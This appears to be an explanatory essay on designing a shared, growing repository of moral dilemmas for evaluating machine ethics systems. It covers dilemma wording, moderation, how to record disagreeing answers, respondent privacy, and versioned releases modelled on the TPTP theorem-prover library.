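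Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, agrees that the answers do not reveal anyone's philosophy, but he thinks psychologists can still use dilemmas to study how people reach decisions, especially if they vary the outcomes. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the harmful option always has the better result, so somebody who cares about saving lives and somebody who does not mind hurting people may give the same answer. Researchers can tell them apart by adding versions in which the harm does not produce the better result. According to Conway, studies of this kind found that people with psychopathic traits are less reluctant to cause harm and less concerned about outcomes. Most of the findings he describes disappear when researchers look only at the ordinary versions.

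This is a strong argument for linking variants. If a chatbot approves of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, a tester could ask whether it would also approve of pushing him to keep five people from missing a meeting. The case of the annoying architect then also belongs in the repository, as a control labeled as one where nobody has a good reason to kill him.

### Wording that steers the reader

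A dilemma can contain a real choice and still push readers towards one option. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, looked for such faults in the dilemmas of Greene's group and in a revised set by Moore and colleagues. They started with 48 dilemmas and dropped both versions of one dilemma because it required unlikely acrobatics. The reader causes the harm directly in 23 of the remaining 46 and indirectly in the other 23.

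Some of the faults that Christensen and colleagues corrected are easy to overlook. In one dilemma, the reader is a safety inspector who suspects that a nuclear plant has broken the rules, and the person to sacrifice is the plant's foreman, so readers may feel that he has brought it on himself. They removed the suspicion from the scenario and changed the background of three other dilemmas for similar reasons.

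People are more willing to act when the text emphasises saving, but some dilemmas used "kill" in the final question and others used "save". The revised dilemmas use both words in the description and a more neutral verb, such as "throw", in the question. Two dilemmas also promised that nobody would ever find out. The team deleted this promise because nobody could be sure of it and because it might make readers think about punishment instead of morality.

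The team also shortened the dilemmas. The personal dilemmas in Moore's set averaged about 169 words, and the English versions of the new ones average 130. Long dilemmas tire participants, but a repository has reason to cut carefully, because someone building a robot may need details that a psychologist does not.

The wording of the question after a dilemma affects the answer. Christensen and colleagues cite research in which people judged an action more severely when asked whether it was "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when asked whether it was "forbidden" or "blameworthy". An entry should therefore store the exact question. Otherwise, two laboratories could use the same dilemma with different questions and mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between their machines.

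The hardest correction concerned intention, meaning whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. Christensen and colleagues broke each story into five parts: what the protagonist does, why she does it, whether some independent mechanism comes in between, how the victim dies, and how the others survive. In their Burning Building dilemma, the protagonist uses the victim's body to break through burning debris, so the rescue depends on the victim. In the Iceberg dilemma, she pushes open a hatch to let oxygen into part of a ship, and the falling hatch kills someone. The others would have survived even if it had missed him. A moderator could ask contributors to identify the same five parts, which anyone who later built a causal model of the case would also need.

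The team then asked 62 psychology students to rate how arousing the dilemmas were on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for the 16 types of dilemma ranged from 5.58 to 6.24. Dilemmas in which the reader's own life was at stake scored 6.02, compared with 5.70 for the rest. In a further test, people's moral judgments depended on all four factors the team had controlled: direct involvement, who benefits, whether the victim would die anyway, and intention.

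These ratings apply only to the Spanish texts, although the team published the set in six languages. But other researchers can now choose dilemmas by their properties, which lets them put together a balanced selection more easily than they could from unlabelled texts. *Meanness trumps language*, a study of bilingual speakers, used 16 of the 46 dilemmas. Eight involved direct harm and eight indirect harm. In each group of eight, the person deciding benefited in four dilemmas and did not in the other four, and each four had two avoidable deaths and two unavoidable ones.

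### Asking readers what a case is about

Contributors can also be wrong about which moral issue their own case raises. One way to check is to test whether respondents can identify the issue, as Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) did in *Moral foundations vignettes*. They wrote 132 short scenarios, each violating one category of moral concern from moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, and found that respondents could identify the violation. They kept the scenarios similar in structure and complexity so that researchers would not mistake the effect of a complicated sentence for the effect of a moral concern. In a second study, they compared the vignettes with existing moral foundations questionnaires.

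In one vignette, a zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it entertain his customers, which violates care. In another, a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body, which violates purity. Nobody in these stories has to make a decision, so they would not qualify for a repository of dilemmas. The method would still work well for dilemmas. A moderator could hide the contributor's label, ask ten people what is at stake, and compare their answers with the label. If the contributor meant to write about privacy and eight of the ten mention safety, the case needs revision.

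Translated entries need a further check. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a Polish study, used 21 of the vignettes. In one original vignette, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans. In the Polish version, the ambassador is Polish and the country is Germany. The change makes sense, but the insult may seem worse because Poland's history with Germany differs from America's with Britain. A repository should store such a translation as a linked variant, not as the same entry in another language.

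*‘It’s not just immoral!’*, a Spanish study from 2025, adapted some of the vignettes as part of a set of 61 behaviours. The team translated English items into Spanish and then back into English to find errors, and experts from two research groups reviewed every item. The expert review matters because back-translation only checks the wording, and only people who know the country can judge whether the behaviour described still offends people there.

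A collection of videos is the closest psychologists have come to running a contributed repository. In *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) asked the public for clips of moral behaviour, which 322 Americans and 253 Australians then rated. The raters reported how wrong the behaviour was, how odd it seemed, how clear the clip was and whether they had seen the clip before. The final set contains 69 videos. The question about clarity would help any moderator, because contributors understand their own cases and may not notice what is unclear to others.

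Such ratings take a lot of work. For *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) collected 820,525 judgments of 2,941 photographs from 2,716 people, or about 279 judgments per photograph. A small repository could not do this for every entry, but it could divide the work among raters. *A Brief Assessment Tool for Investigating Facets of Moral Judgment* describes how researchers improved a set of everyday vignettes that only 30 people had rated, in sessions of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours. They made three 39-vignette subsets, which each take 10 to 25 minutes to complete, and recruited 661 people, or about 220 per subset. Volunteers for a repository are also more likely to agree to short sessions.

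### Skewed coverage

A collection can give a distorted picture even if every entry is good. Kahane suggests that psychologists use sacrificial dilemmas so often largely because Greene's first scanner study appeared in a major journal. Other researchers copied the method, and after that it was easier to build on existing work than to invent new material. He would have started with simple cases such as malicious lies and bullying. Machine ethics has a similar history with the trolley problem, and a repository that accepted every contribution would probably overrepresent it too.

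Gaps can also make results impossible to interpret. In Moore's set, every dilemma with direct harm also used the victim as a means. If participants rejected these dilemmas more often, researchers could not tell whether the objection was to killing with one's own hands or to using a person. Christensen and colleagues had to write dilemmas in which direct harm is a side effect, but they managed only 7, compared with 16 in which it is a means.

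Their four factors, with two values each, give 2⁴ = 16 types of dilemma. Each additional two-valued factor, such as whether a human or a machine decides, would double that number. No repository can fill every combination equally. Moderators can choose the few properties that matter most to users, perhaps the type of machine and the ability the entry tests, and publish a table showing how many entries have each combination. They should count a case and all its variants as one entry, so that forty versions of the footbridge dilemma don't look like broad coverage.

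The same table could guide requests for new cases. Christensen and colleagues restricted their set to dilemmas about killing, because people may judge a lie more leniently after reading about several deaths. This is good practice for an experiment but not for a general repository, which can contain lies, thefts and deaths and let experimenters select one kind.

Hardly any of the cases in the collections that researchers took from Reddit in 2025 involve machines. This is unlikely to change unless somebody specifically asks for cases that do.

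The people who rate entries can be unrepresentative too. The 62 students who rated the Spanish dilemmas all studied psychology. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, 25 university-educated employees of two Tehran hospitals rated 150 short vignettes on 13 scales. Their judgments mostly matched American ones, which is reassuring for everyday cases. But 25 hospital employees cannot represent Iran, and people with similar educations may agree across borders more than their neighbours do. Each entry should state who rated it, where and when.

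### Machine-written submissions and the moderator's time

Language models can write more dilemmas in minutes than a moderator can read in a month. Some of these will be useful, and STREAM already contains many such cases. But machine-written text lacks some of the signs of carelessness that moderators rely on. A person who has not thought a case through often writes a confused paragraph, whereas a model can write a fluent one in which nobody has a real choice. A model that writes a hundred dilemmas may also reuse one plot many times with different names, which a word-based duplicate check would miss.

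Banning model-written submissions would be a mistake, because a moderator probably could not recognise them. Contributors can instead state whether a model wrote or edited the text, and which one. Testers could then check whether a model does better on cases written by itself or a closely related model. Limiting each person to, say, five pending submissions would protect the moderator from overload even if some contributors did not disclose that they had used a model.

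People can easily underestimate how long it takes to check submissions. Suppose a moderator needs 15 minutes for each one. Ten submissions a week would take two and a half hours, which a lecturer might manage as a side project. At the same rate, checking all 13,576 cases in *Moral Compass*, the 2025 benchmark made from Reddit posts, would take 3,394 hours, or around two years of full-time work. Its builders understandably asked ethicists to check only 32 cases.

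A moderator who receives a large batch can check a sample of it. If she examines n cases and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of the whole batch are faulty. Even 32 faultless cases would leave room for a fault rate of around 9%, or some 1,200 cases in *Moral Compass*. With 300 faultless cases, the limit falls to 1%, and the check takes 75 hours. These limits assume that she picks the cases at random and recognises every fault. If she finds faults, she can return the batch to the contributor, who has more reason than she does to spend time correcting it.

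### A review procedure

When time is short, a moderator should start with the checks that take seconds and seek outside readers only for entries that have passed every other check.

| Step | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | The contributor states the source, any use of a language model, and any system she has a stake in | None beyond common sense. Bjørgen and colleagues planned validated accounts but did not test them |
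| 2. Search for duplicates | A program lists the five closest entries. The moderator merges duplicates and links variants | Little for the program. Conway describes studies that needed variants to separate two motives |
| 3. Is there a choice? | The moderator checks that the decision lies ahead, that the text lists the options, and that the contributor has labelled easy cases and controls | Good evidence that the fault matters, from McGuire and colleagues. The test itself comes from Kohno and colleagues' experience |
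| 4. Wording | The moderator looks for loaded verbs, blame in the background story and promises about the future, and fixes the exact question | Good. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on the verbs and the question |
| 5. Outside readers | About ten people say what is at stake and whether the text is clear, without seeing the contributor's label | Good for the method, from Clifford and colleagues and from McCurrie and colleagues. The number ten is a guess |
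| 6. Larger trial | For entries that testers will score, more people answer in short batches, and the repository stores results for each entry | Good. Greene accepted that only results for single items exposed the fault in his data |
| 7. Coverage | Every few months, the moderator counts families of entries and asks for missing kinds | Moore's set shows what gaps can do. Nobody has shown that requests fill them |

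Most of this evidence comes from experiments on people. A loaded verb may have a stronger or weaker effect on a language model than on a person, and it will not affect a robot that receives only sensor data. Moderators could test the effect of an edit by running both versions of the entry through a few systems before deleting the original.

The engineer's lorry case would pass the first two steps quickly. At the third, the moderator might point out that, besides taking control or leaving the driver alone, the driving system could sound an alarm or slow down. At the fourth, she would replace "terrorist" with "driver", because the system does not know who is at the wheel. Ten readers might then disagree about whether the case is mainly about the pedestrians' safety or the driver's authority. It is about both, so the entry should list both. The case can be useful without a scored answer.

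## Recording answers when people disagree

A moderator can check a dilemma thoroughly and still have no correct answer to store with it. Dennis and colleagues list this as the last of their four challenges for benchmarks. They see no consensus on the right answers, or even on which decisions involve ethics. People also rank privacy, mental health and benefits to society differently, especially when the outcomes are uncertain. Dennis and colleagues think this makes ethics sensitive to the preferences of the people concerned, but not relative. They want benchmarks to allow a range of acceptable outcomes, and suggest judging a system partly by the reasons it gives.

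Testers score a system's output against a reference answer, which can be a single answer or a range of answers. Researchers have used four main kinds: a majority vote, the full distribution of responses, an expert's opinion, and a checklist of what good reasoning should include.

### Majority votes and response distributions

Suppose 100 people answer two dilemmas. On the first, 51 of them say an action is permissible, and on the second, 95 do. The majority label is "permissible" for both, so a model that always outputs "permissible" gets a perfect score, even though people were almost evenly divided on the first dilemma.

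A response distribution records the share of respondents who chose each answer. For questions with two possible answers, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* measures how far a model is from people like this:

distance = |share of people who say "permissible" − share of the model's answers that are "permissible"|

Testers measure a model's share of "permissible" answers by asking it the same question many times. A model that always answers "permissible" has a share of 100%, which is 49 percentage points from the human share on the first dilemma and 5 points on the second.

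Averages can still mislead. A program that ignored the text and said "permissible" half the time would be off by 1 point on the first dilemma and 45 on the second. Its average error of 23 points would be lower than the other model's 27. Testers should therefore report results for divided and near-unanimous dilemmas separately.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares models' verdicts with 51,776 human judgements on 1,618 dilemmas retold from Reddit posts, an average of 32 judgements per dilemma. The best single models were about 25 points from people overall, and a panel of different models was 22 points away. The models came close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel, and even the best models often gave only one verdict, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025)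 similarly reports that models deciding how to allocate scarce resources can seem to agree with people in clear cases but differ sharply from them in contested ones.

Russo's team then changed the prompts to give the model a few values to reason with before each answer. They drew the values at random, weighted by how often people mentioned them when explaining their verdicts on that topic. The average distance fell from 22 points to 8, and on low-consensus dilemmas from 31 to 5. The low-consensus result is less impressive than it looks because, if between 50% and 60% of people agree on a verdict, a program that splits its answers evenly is never more than 10 points off, whatever the dilemma is about. The prompts clearly made the models less one-sided, but the distance alone cannot show that their answers depended on what people were disagreeing about.

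The human share is also only an estimate. If a population is evenly divided, the standard error for a random sample of 32 people is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or about 9 percentage points. With 400 people it is 2.5 points. A repository should therefore store the number of respondents next to every percentage. Reddit commenters are not a random sample, and they can read earlier replies before giving their verdict.

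Some machines shouldn't try to match the distribution of people's answers, even if it is measured perfectly. A self-driving car that matched a divided public on the Tunnel dilemma would sometimes hit the child and sometimes hit the wall, for no reason that either victim's family would accept. A chatbot that matched the answers to the dilemma on which 95% of people agreed would side with the other 5% in one conversation out of twenty, even if their view was cruel. Distributions suit programs meant to predict or describe what people think. For programs that give advice, the researchers point out that a user typically sees only one reply, which they suggest could present several moral perspectives. Testers would then have to score the reply's content instead of counting verdicts.

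### What STREAM recorded

STREAM, the Chinese platform, asked its volunteers for more than a verdict. Each record contains an identifier for the respondent and three answers:

- **Judgement:** moral, immoral, ambiguous, or unrelated to morality.
- **Degree:** six levels, from "slightly" to "extremely".
- **Confidence:** four levels, from "not very certain" to "very certain".

The extra fields capture differences between respondents that a simple vote would miss. In the published sample, one respondent was very certain that it was ambiguous whether Heinz should have stolen the medicine for his wife, while another called the theft moral but was not very certain.

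In 2023, Wang and colleagues selected 120 scenarios to compare language models with people. They used 1,062 of the platform's 12,498 judgements, all by respondents in China aged 18 to 44 with at least a bachelor's degree. They took the majority's judgement on each scenario as the human answer, which left out the ratings of degree and confidence. They asked each model about each scenario five times and used its most frequent answer.

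They then measured the association between the two sets of answers with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of scenarios, and k is the number of different answers used by the people or by the model, whichever is smaller. The statistic χ² measures how much the pairs of answers differ from those expected if the people's and the model's answers were unrelated. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if one side's answers perfectly predict the other's. GPT-4 scored 0.637 and Claude 2 scored 0.623, the highest scores among the models tested.

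These figures measure how strongly a model's answers are associated with people's answers, not the percentage it got right. In a simplified case where people called 60 actions moral and 60 immoral, a model that agreed with them on 49 of each would match people on 82% of the scenarios and have a V of 0.63. A second model that always gave the opposite of the first model's answers would have the same V, because its answers would be just as informative about people's answers. If the first model agreed with people on one more scenario, its V would rise by about 0.017, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 2.

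The human judgements were not very stable either, because 1,062 judgements of 120 scenarios come to about nine per scenario. If 60% of a population would call an action moral and 40% immoral, a random group of nine people would still produce an "immoral" majority about 27% of the time. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be due to which people happened to answer. Both models are now long out of date, and STREAM's format for recording judgements is probably more useful today than its ranking.

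### Expert opinions

An expert can consider details that a voter would skip and say what to do next. *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 196 cases with expert opinions from two websites on research and professional ethics, and tests four language models on 51 of them.

In one case, a graduate student working late synthesises a compound that she and a postdoctoral researcher have been trying to make for months. The next morning, she finds him telling the head of the project that he has verified it, without mentioning her. According to the expert opinion, science has no formula for dividing credit. The opinion lists possible grounds, such as originality and perseverance, and recommends asking experienced scientists in a related field to settle the dispute if the head of the project cannot. This advice is useful, but testers could not turn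 it into a label for who deserves the credit.

Du and colleagues scored the models on how closely their answers resembled the experts' opinions. Language models first summarised each expert opinion under five headings, such as key factors and proposed solutions, and the tested models wrote their answers under the same headings. The score combined four measures of text similarity: similarity in meaning counted for 54%, and shared words, phrases and spelling made up the rest. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.45.

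These scores, which the paper calls accuracy, measure how similar a model's answer is to the expert's, not whether it is right. As in the search for duplicates, a single "not" can reverse the advice while barely changing the similarity. A model could also lose points for giving better advice than the expert. The researchers chose the four measures that best reproduced their own ranking of ten model answers, so the scores also depend partly on their taste.

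Expert opinions are most convincing where a profession has rules and experience to draw on, as in research ethics or medicine. But if a case has only one opinion, users cannot tell whether other experts would agree. A repository could ask three experts to answer independently and store all three opinions with each expert's name and field. The entry would then show any disagreement, and nobody would have to decide which expert was right.

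### Checklists for reasoning

Some collections record no correct answers. One example, *DailyDilemmas*, by Chiu, Jiang and Choi, contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas written with the help of GPT-4. According to Dennis and colleagues, each dilemma has two possible actions, and the collection lists who is affected and which values are at stake for each action. Researchers can use it to see which values a model tends to put first, but not to judge whether the model chose badly.

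*MoReBench* uses some of these dilemmas and adds a way to grade the answers. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, at least 20 per scenario. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests or to explain a trade-off. The expert who writes a criterion gives it a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful), and another expert reviews the list.

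Here is a short, invented list of answers for the case of Hal, who could break into Carla's house to take the insulin he needs. One answer is that he should break in, and the other is that he should not.

| Criterion | Weight | "Break in" | "Stay out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers whether Carla needs the insulin herself | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Looks for other help, such as an ambulance | +2 | No | Yes |
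| Says that Hal should make up for any loss or damage | +1 | Yes | No |
| Recommends threatening Carla | −3 | No | No |

An answer earns points for meeting criteria with positive weights and for avoiding those with negative weights. The maximum here is 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9. The "break in" answer gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or 78%, and the "stay out" answer gets 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or 89%. Both score well, although they give opposite advice.

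*MoReBench* tested whether its checklists favoured one side. For 30 cases, some experts wrote careful arguments for one conclusion and others for the alternative. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although a sample of 30 would reveal only a fairly large bias. Both averages are also well below the maximum of 1, so a thoughtful person would probably not get full marks.

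Individual checklists may be less neutral than the averages suggest. One of the five categories of criteria covers avoiding illegal or harmful advice. Because burglary is illegal, an expert who wrote such a criterion for Hal's case would be deciding part of the dilemma in advance.

Checklists also shift some of the disagreement from what someone should do to whether an answer meets specific criteria. Two people may dispute whether Hal should break in but agree on whether an answer mentions Carla's needs. When pairs of experts judged whether answers met the criteria, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model graded the rest because there were too many answers for people to check.

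The 2025 results show why testers might want more than verdicts. On average, the reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those for logically weighing considerations. A model can learn to avoid dangerous advice without becoming good at explaining a trade-off. In a companion set of 150 scenarios, models must reason according to a named theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 56.7% on a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. This test is fair whichever theory is true because the instructions specify the standard.

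The choice between the four kinds depends mainly on what a tester wants to claim.

| Reference answer | What a high score supports | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The system usually agrees with most respondents | Easy cases, where the majority is overwhelming |
| Response distribution | The system's answers are divided much as people's are | Programs that predict or describe opinion |
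| Expert opinion | The system reaches conclusions similar to a specialist's, if the scoring compares conclusions | Fields with professional rules |
| Checklist | The system considers what the experts thought important | Advice on cases with several defensible answers |

An entry can record answers in more than one of these ways. Hal's case could include both a distribution and a checklist, as long as users can see which one a published score refers to.

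### Counting opinions is already a moral choice

LaCroix objected that surveys give information about the respondents, not about what is right. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, add that researchers don't avoid moral questions by combining people's judgements, because they still have to decide whom to ask, how to weigh the answers and which rule to combine them with. Each decision can change the outcome.

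One of their examples shows how much the rule matters even before anyone votes. A program must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. The program uses three facts, each of which can count for an option (+), against it (−) or neither way (0).

| Fact about the photograph | Censor | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | + | − |
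| It is in the public domain | 0 | + |
| It is a historical document | − | + |

The same facts and signs can lead to different results, depending on how the program uses them. If it counts the plus signs, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If it uses only the most important fact for each option, and its designers choose the photograph's historical value for censoring and the child's nakedness for keeping, both options get a minus and tie. If a single minus is enough to rule an option out, the program may choose neither.

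Combining the views of several people causes similar trouble. Suppose a monitoring robot could follow a patient into the bathroom, wait outside, or wait and check on him after a while. Three relatives rank the options:

- Anna cares most about safety: enter, then check later, then wait.
- Ben wants a compromise: check later, then wait, then enter.
- Cara cares most about privacy, but thinks that bursting in later is worse than being there from the start: wait, then enter, then check later.

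Anna and Cara prefer entering to checking later, Anna and Ben prefer checking later to waiting, and Ben and Cara prefer waiting to entering. Whichever option the robot chooses, two of the three relatives prefer the same alternative. In Baum and Slavkovik's summary, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. A repository should therefore store each person's full ranking when there are more than two options, so that users can apply different rules and see whether the winner changes.

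A repository can record opinions without endorsing them. Suppose 73 of 120 adults surveyed in Norway say they would stop the lorry. A record of that result can be accurate whether or not stopping it is right. It would also be useful to someone who thinks the majority is wrong and wants to know how many people to persuade. Moderators can make the distinction clear by naming the field "responses" rather than "correct answer" and by not publishing a majority label for divided cases.

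This reply defends recording the answers, but developers may still advertise a system as ethical because it matches them, as LaCroix feared. Choosing whose answers the repository records also remains a moral choice. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) asks how designers who want a machine to follow society's views should define society. Baum argues that they have to decide this at the start and cannot leave it to the machine. Future generations, for example, will have to live with many of our decisions but cannot be surveyed.

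The average answer can be irrelevant even when everybody has responded. Baum and Slavkovik imagine a person who considers nudity intrinsically wrong and wants their smartphone to block such images. Other people's standards should not override that wish, since the phone is the user's own. An entry about a personal device could therefore record separately what respondents would want for themselves and what they would impose on others.

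Open voting is also vulnerable to cheating. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate society's aggregate values to bias the systems that follow them. A small repository would be an easy target, because five coordinated voters can decide any question that only nine people answer. Moderators could record answers from self-selected visitors and an invited panel separately, and investigate if the two suddenly diverged.

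### What to store about respondents

Users need to know who answered before they can interpret a distribution of answers. STREAM asks its volunteers for their age, gender, country or region, education and religious belief. Dennis and colleagues describe *UniMoral*, by Kumar and Jurgens, as a collection of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish that includes its annotators' moral and cultural profiles. Researchers can use it to test whether a model predicts one group's choices better than another's. They still need to be careful when comparing languages, since Kumar and Jurgens name automated translation as a limitation.

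The same information about experts is also useful. Of the 53 experts who wrote the *MoReBench* checklists, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and nearly three-quarters were men. Philosophers elsewhere might include different considerations, such as duties to parents or to a community. Users can suspect such a gap only if the repository records who the experts were.

Each added demographic detail makes respondents easier to identify. Five age bands, two genders, ten countries, four levels of education and five religions give 2,000 combinations. In a panel of 51 people, like STREAM's, many respondents would have a combination that nobody else shared. A colleague who knew that they had taken part could find their answers without a name, and those answers may reveal their views on infidelity or euthanasia.

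Permanent identifiers add to the privacy risk. STREAM removes identifying details, but in its published sample the same respondent number can appear under several scenarios. Anyone can see, for example, that respondent ID42 condemned Heinz and approved of the courier who stopped to put out a fire. Two linked answers are harmless, but the average volunteer gave 245. However, researchers need linked answers to find out whether people who reject one variant of a dilemma also reject another.

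Researchers can also infer personal details that people never gave them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* removed usernames and published retellings instead of the original posts, which protects the people in the stories. But it also estimated commenters' age, gender and political leaning from the forums where they had written, then had models answer as people with those traits. The models' answers were no closer to the human ones than those of the best models without these profiles. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason to ask what a personal detail will be used for before collecting it.

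A public entry could list only the number of respondents, how the researchers recruited them, the country, the language, the date, the exact question and the number of people who chose each option, including "not sure". It could also give results by age or religion, one characteristic at a time and only for groups of at least 20 or so. Researchers who need linked answers could apply for access to the full records and promise not to try to identify anyone. This would slow some studies, and small minorities would often disappear from the public tables. If only four respondents belong to a particular religion and researchers cannot recruit more, the repository's maintainers have to either hide the group's disagreement or expose the people who disagreed.

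## Comparing systems on a collection that keeps growing

A repository that accepts new dilemmas every month becomes a slightly different test each time. If two laboratories publish scores from tests run a year apart, someone comparing them could easily mistake the worse system for the better one.

### What two studies have to share

Two studies can compare their results only if they used the same

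- entries, or at least a set of shared entries on which both report separately
- wording, including the question at the end of each case
- encoding, meaning the formulas, numbers or sensor data into which somebody translated the case
- reference answers
- scoring rule.

Encoding is the easiest of these to overlook. Because the Tunnel dilemma has two translations that list different harms, two laboratories could cite the same entry, use the same kind of system and still get different results.

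The reference answer to an entry can change while its text stays the same. Suppose 104 of 200 respondents call an action permissible, and the moderators then recruit 100 more people, of whom 40 agree. The share who call it permissible falls from 52% to 48%, which reverses the majority answer. A system that answered "permissible" both times would be marked right before the new responses and wrong after them.

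The scoring rule matters most when systems may decline to answer. Suppose one system answers only 60 of 100 entries and gets 57 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The first system scores higher, 95% to 80%, if testers count only the questions each system answered, but lower, 57% to 80%, if they count all of them. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how the system will be used. A hospital might prefer a system that refers hard cases to a doctor, but a self-driving car facing the Tunnel dilemma cannot refer the decision to anyone else.

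### Two systems that both score 80%

In an invented example, system A gets 80 of a repository's 100 entries right. Over the next year, contributors add 50 harder entries. System B then gets 120 of 150 right, so both systems score 80%.

But B got 90 of the original 100 entries right and only 30 of the 50 new ones. On the entries both systems were tested on, B is ten points ahead. To check whether that lead could be luck, testers need to know how each system did on each entry.

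| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| A wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The 77 entries that both got right and the 7 that both got wrong do not help to separate the systems. That leaves 16 entries on which only one of them was right. If A and B were equally good, each of these 16 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that A would win three or fewer is

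(1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ = 697 / 65,536 ≈ 0.011

The four numbers in brackets are how many ways A could win none, one, two or three of the 16. B could equally have been the one with so few wins, so testers double the result. This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. Statisticians call the procedure an exact McNemar test.

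The totals alone are not enough to calculate the p-value. A and B could also have scored 80 and 90 if B alone had been right on 20 entries and A alone on 10. The same calculation would then give a p-value of about 0.10, which is much weaker evidence. Laboratories should therefore publish their result for every entry.

The test also works only if the entries are identical in both trials. If a moderator rewrote an entry after A got it wrong and B then got it right, we can't tell whether B is better or the new text is clearer. Suppose this happened to 5 of the 13 entries that only B got right. Without those 5, the split is 8 to 3, and the p-value rises to about 0.23.

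Variants cause a related problem, because the test treats every entry as separate evidence. If 10 of B's 13 wins were versions of the footbridge dilemma, B might only be better at that one dilemma. When testers count the ten as one, the split is 4 to 3, which is almost no evidence that B is better.

A buyer should also read the three entries that only A got right. If one of them describes a household robot that should stop vacuuming when a child is near the stairs, B's better average may not matter much.

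### How a library for theorem provers grows

Dennis and colleagues use the Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers (TPTP) library as one of their models. TPTP is for testing programs that try to prove a conjecture from given axioms. It was first released on 12 November 1993, and by release 9.2.0 it contained 26,264 problems in 57 domains.

Researchers had by then been sharing test problems for about 25 years. The history in the TPTP manual begins with problems that Larry Wos circulated in the late 1960s. Later collections included 63 problems printed in full in 1976 and an electronic set from Argonne National Laboratory in 1988. But researchers usually assembled these collections while working on one particular prover. Some also tuned a problem by hand, leaving out irrelevant formulas or adding helpful intermediate results, and could still use its old name. Machine ethics researchers first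 called for a common database in 2016, so they are not unusually slow by comparison.

The library makes few demands on contributors. According to TPTP's *Quick Installation Guide*, they should use a template and fill in its header as far as they can, and any unambiguous representation of the formulas will do. An ethics repository could be similarly lenient with an engineer who knows her lorry but not Prolog. (Louise Dennis is on the list of people who have contributed problems to TPTP, so at least one would-be builder of an ethics benchmark has seen the process from the contributor's side.)

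Competition also gives people a reason to contribute problems. Developers enter their provers in a yearly contest that draws largely on problems from the library, and they improve the provers in order to win. Somebody who contributes a problem from her own work may therefore get a better tool for solving it. If an ethics repository ran a similar contest, the engineer could hope that several teams would spend a few months working on her lorry dilemma.

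Each problem has a permanent name. In `GRP194+1`, the letters stand for group theory, 194 is the number of the underlying problem, the plus sign shows which logical language the file uses, and 1 is the version. Another formulation of the same problem keeps the number 194 but has a different ending. If the maintainers withdraw or rename a file, they change its extension to `.rm` and add a comment explaining what happened, so the old name never refers to anything else. A repository of dilemmas could call the Tunnel `VEH0017-1` when both deaths are certain and `VEH0017-2` when they are only likely. It should use more than three digits for the problem number, because three were too few for some of the theorem provers' domains.

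The maintainers also publish TPTP in fixed, numbered releases. In v9.3.0, the 9 changes when the library gains an important new feature, the 3 when it gains test problems, and the 0 when somebody corrects an error. Anyone can report a mistake in a published release. The maintainers then add the faulty file to a public list but leave the release unchanged, so that people who used it can still say exactly what they tested.

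Release announcements show readers what has changed. *TPTP v9.3.0* (Sutcliffe, 2026), for example, lists 97 new problems in typed higher-order logic, one of the library's languages. The TPTP website keeps an archive of earlier releases.

An ethics repository could accept submissions every day and twice a year publish a frozen release, which nobody alters afterwards. System A's team would cite release 1.0.0. A year later, system B's team would use release 1.2.0 and report two results: 80% on all 150 entries, and 90% on the 100 that had not changed since A's test. Running A on the 50 new entries would be even better, but machine ethics papers rarely include source code, so a later team can often compare the systems only on the shared entries.

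TPTP's reporting rules would need little change. Users should state the release, give the exact name of each problem, leave the formulas unaltered or list every change, and record all settings and any extra information they gave the prover. For a language model, the settings would include the full prompt. The maintainers also suggest a sentence authors can use to declare that they followed the guidelines.

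The provers may not use the information in a problem's header unless the researchers say so. This rule would be even more important for dilemmas, because an entry's header might list "harm to a person outside the car" as a relevant quality, and a system that reads it would not have to identify the harm itself.

### Harder entries or worse systems?

When average scores fall from one release to the next, either the new entries are harder or the newer systems are worse. TPTP gives each problem a difficulty rating from 0 to 1. The rating is the share of provers that fail to solve the problem, excluding any prover if another solves everything it does and more. If four provers remain and one fails, the rating is 0.25.

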